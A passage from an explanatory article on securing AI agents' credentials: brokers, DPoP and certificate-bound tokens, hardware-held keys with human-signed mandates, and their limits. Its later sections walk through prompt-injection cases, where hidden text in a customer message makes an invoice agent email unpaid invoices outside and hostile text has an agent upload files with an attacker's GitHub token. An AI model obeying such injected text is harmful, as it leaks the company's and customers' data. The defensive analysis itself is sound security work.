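OpenAI's sample code sends a test key to httpbin.org, a site that returns the headers it receives, and prompts the model to report what it sees. OpenAI promises in its documentation that real values don't appear in text the model can see. To keep that promise here, the program would also have to remove the key from the site's response, a step the documentation doesn't mention. Customers can run the sample with a fake key to find out whether the program does this. With any broker, they should check whether a service they plan to use repeats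 credentials in its responses or error messages.

### The broker as a target and a point of failure

A broker brings together credentials that used to be spread over many files. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a broker for the company's Hermes agent. An attacker who takes over the sandbox gets only tokens that work behind the proxy, but one who takes over the proxy could get the real keys and read everything the agent sends and receives, since the proxy decrypts that traffic.

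An attacker can sometimes use the credentials in a vault without breaking into it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use the workspace's vaults when starting an agent. A vault holds up to 20 credentials, and each user normally has one vault. In a workspace with 500 users, one leaked API key could therefore let an attacker use as many as 10,000 credentials without seeing any of them. That API key is a bootstrap secret and needs at least as much protection as the credentials it lets someone use.

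*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, recommends running a similar component as a separate process that accepts only a fixed set of message types. It also recommends that the component give the same answer to every request it refuses, because an attacker could use different error messages to work out its rules. Subramanian and Sengupta say these precautions reduce the risk of theft but don't eliminate it.

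A broker failure also stops every request immediately, including those to services with static keys, whereas agents can keep working after an issuer failure until their tokens expire. A company can run several copies of the broker, but each copy needs access to the vault and becomes another target for attackers.

### Tokens that need a private key

The broker's token is still an ordinary bearer token once it reaches the billing service, so a thief could use a copy from the service's logs. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard also known as RFC 9449, prevent this by tying the token to a key:

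1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it attaches a small JWT called a proof, which contains the public key and which the client signs with the private key.
2. The issuer checks the signature and puts a hash of the public key into the access token, in a claim named `cnf`.
3. For every request to the service, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token.

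For the invoice request, the proof's payload might look like this:

```
{"jti": "proof-5831", "htm": "GET",
 "htu": "https://billing-api/invoices",
 "iat": 1796353260, "ath": "Vt3kQ9..."}
```

The `htm` and `htu` claims give the request's method and address, `iat` gives the time (03:01 UTC), and `ath` is a hash of the access token. The service checks the proof's signature with the public key in the proof's header. It then checks that this key matches the hash in the token, that `ath` matches the token, that the method and address match the request, and that the proof is recent.

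A thief who copied only the token can't produce a valid proof. Signing with a different key would give a valid signature, but that key's hash wouldn't match the one in the token. What else the thief has makes a large difference:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The token | Nothing, if the service checks proofs |
| The token and one proof | Repeat a request to the same address for a short time, unless the service remembers each proof's jti |
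| The token and the private key | Use the token until it expires |
| Control of a program that can sign with the key | Send requests through that program |

A proof covers little of the request, leaving out the body and the part of the address after the question mark. A thief who quickly reused the proof above could ask for paid invoices instead of unpaid ones. Services can prevent this by accepting each jti only once.

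When a client using DPoP has no secret or key registered with the issuer, like the assistant on Maria's laptop, the issuer must also tie its refresh tokens to the client's DPoP key. A 30-day refresh token in an old log is therefore useless without that key.

The main practical limit of DPoP is that the service receiving the token must support it. Fett and colleagues expect that a service without DPoP support will probably ignore the `cnf` claim and accept the token as a bearer token. If a company turns on DPoP at its issuer but not at the billing service, DPoP won't stop someone from using a stolen access token at the billing service.

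An older standard, RFC 8705, ties the token to a certificate. The client presents the certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and signs a record of the opening messages with the matching private key. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate in the token, and the service checks that hash against the certificate on the connection. The client signs once per connection instead of once per request, so there is no separate proof for a thief to copy. But many companies decrypt traffic at a separate machine in front of the service, and that machine must pass on the certificate's details. Fett and colleagues say certificates are also awkward for users in web browsers, which is one reason for DPoP.

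When an agent uses a broker, the broker should hold the private key. With RFC 8705, the agent's connection ends at the broker, so a certificate presented by the agent would never reach the service. With DPoP, the agent would need the real token to compute `ath`, but the broker is meant to keep that token from the agent.

### When the private key sits beside the token

If a developer stores the private key in the same .env file as the token, anyone who can read the file gets both. Malicious software like the altered Nx packages could copy them together, and the token would be no safer than a bearer token.

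Secure hardware can hold a key that programs can use to sign but cannot copy. An attacker who controls the agent's process could therefore sign proofs for as long as that control lasts. The attacker could also sign proofs with future dates and steal them along with the token. Each proof contains the hash of an existing token, so these proofs stop working when the token expires, after at most 15 minutes for the invoice token. A service can block proofs made in advance by requiring each proof to include a recent random value that the service chose.

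### A test of a 160-line broker

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combined a broker with tokens tied to a particular program. They compared two systems, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. In the "default runtime", which they built to represent common practice, the main agent passes its one broad bearer token unchanged to its sub-agents and lets the model decide which actions are allowed. In the other system, a broker of about 160 lines of Python issues a narrower token each time one agent gives work to another, and checks every tool call itself.

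| Threat | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text makes the agent misuse its authority | Succeeds | Blocked, because the token covers only the task |
| An attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere | Succeeds | Blocked, because the token names the program that may use it |
| The agent tries an action outside its task | Succeeds | Blocked, because the broker decides instead of the model |
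| An attacker takes over a sub-agent | Succeeds | Blocked beyond the sub-agent's own task |

The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a limit from a token or using an expired one, and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a captured sub-agent could perform all 8,100 in the default runtime but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

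These results mainly confirm that the program does what its designers intended. The default runtime was bound to fail because it has no check outside the model. The 8,100 and the 1.5 also follow from the set-up, since they are the size of the invented environment and the average size of the tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the reduction than on the broker's figure not growing with the environment. The 200,000 rejected tokens are weak evidence of security, because nobody could realistically guess a valid signature by chance, but they do suggest that the code has no gross mistake in how it reads tokens.

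The pair tested their own design in their own scenarios, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the code. The test used abstract pairs of tools and resources instead of real services, and no live model. As they had expected, one additional attack succeeded when the attacker had a stolen token and could also pass as the program it belonged to. Keeping the private key beside the token creates the same weakness.

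Their survey of existing software is more directly useful in practice. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, have no built-in limits of this kind, so each developer has to add them. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also cite a study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. A broker's vault doesn't protect those servers, because an agent that can reach them doesn't need a credential.

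### Keys in hardware and limits signed by a person

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, would add approval by a named person. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. A separate program on the agent's machine would keep a private key for each service in secure hardware and use it only within a mandate, a list of limits that a person signs with their own passkey.

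For an invoice agent, the mandate might allow reading invoices until the end of the month and require fresh approval for any change. A change would then work like this:

1. The agent asks to correct an amount on an invoice.
2. The agent's framework reads the billing service's address from the live connection. The model can't supply the address, so hostile text can't make it request a signature for another site.
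3. The authenticator finds that the mandate requires approval and sends a description of this one change to the person's phone.
4. The person approves with their passkey. The approval covers only this change, so the agent can't reuse it.
5. The authenticator signs the request. The service checks the signatures and the mandate, and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key with DPoP.

If the agent gives work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can't exceed the first one's limits.

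Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. He thinks the design would have blocked the Nx attack because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. He is probably right that the attack couldn't have copied credentials, but malicious software on the machine could still try to get the authenticator to sign its requests. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it started, and Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't reliably identify which program sent a request. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, the design falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens.

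### Permitted but harmful requests

The most serious objection to brokers, key-bound tokens and mandates is that none of them solves the confused deputy problem. Suppose the invoice agent may read invoices and send email. A customer's message contains hidden text telling the agent to email all unpaid invoices to an outside address. Reading the invoices and sending the email are both permitted, so the broker attaches the right token to each request, and the attacker gets the invoices without ever obtaining a token.

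*Delegation Without Trust* lists misuse of the agent's authority as blocked, but that doesn't refute this objection. It defines this misuse as "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". A broker that checks only permission can stop such a request if it falls outside the narrowed token's permissions, as it presumably did in the test, but the broker will let through a harmful request that the task allows.

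Defenders can reply that narrower permissions leave less room for harm. An agent that only summarises invoices doesn't need to send email. If an agent does need to, the administrator can limit recipients to the company's own addresses. A rule like the one for the invoice request can't enforce that limit, because it covers only the site, method and path, and the recipient's address is usually in the body. Someone has to write a tool or broker rule specific to the email service, which is practical for a few important actions but not for every command a coding agent might write.

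Fixed destinations help for the same reason, but an attacker can still receive data through a trusted site. OpenAI warns customers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, yet its example for downloading software lists github.com, where anyone can open an account. Hostile text could include the attacker's own GitHub token and instruct the agent to upload files with it. The broker wouldn't replace that token, and a list of approved domains wouldn't stop the upload. A rule that also limits the path to the company's own repositories would block it.

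Human approval can catch harmful requests that no rule anticipates, if people have time to read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day, 20 of which change something, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every request would take more than eight hours a day, compared with 10 minutes for the changes alone. Ganesan limits approvals to listed actions for this reason, but he still expects approval fatigue and says only user studies can show whether people read the prompts carefully. Even a careful reader may not know that the new bank account on an invoice belongs to a thief. In the email example, requiring approval only for changes to invoices would not have helped, because the agent didn't change any invoices.

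Requests that are harmless one at a time can also add up to a theft. An agent that reads individual invoices as part of its job probably has no reason to read the whole archive. Surapani and colleagues call limits on cumulative access "aggregation bounds" and name them as one of the main unsolved problems in this field. A broker can count the requests that pass through it, so it could easily enforce a limit of 200 invoices a night. Setting a limit across several services is much harder, as is choosing one that never blocks legitimate work in a busy month.

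Surapani and colleagues also recommend checking what prompted a request. The system would record that the instruction to send the invoices came from a customer's message, not the user, and would refuse to act on it. This addresses the objection more directly than a narrower token does. But an invoice agent has to let customers' messages influence its work, for instance when a customer disputes an amount, so the system would still need a rule for which influences to allow.
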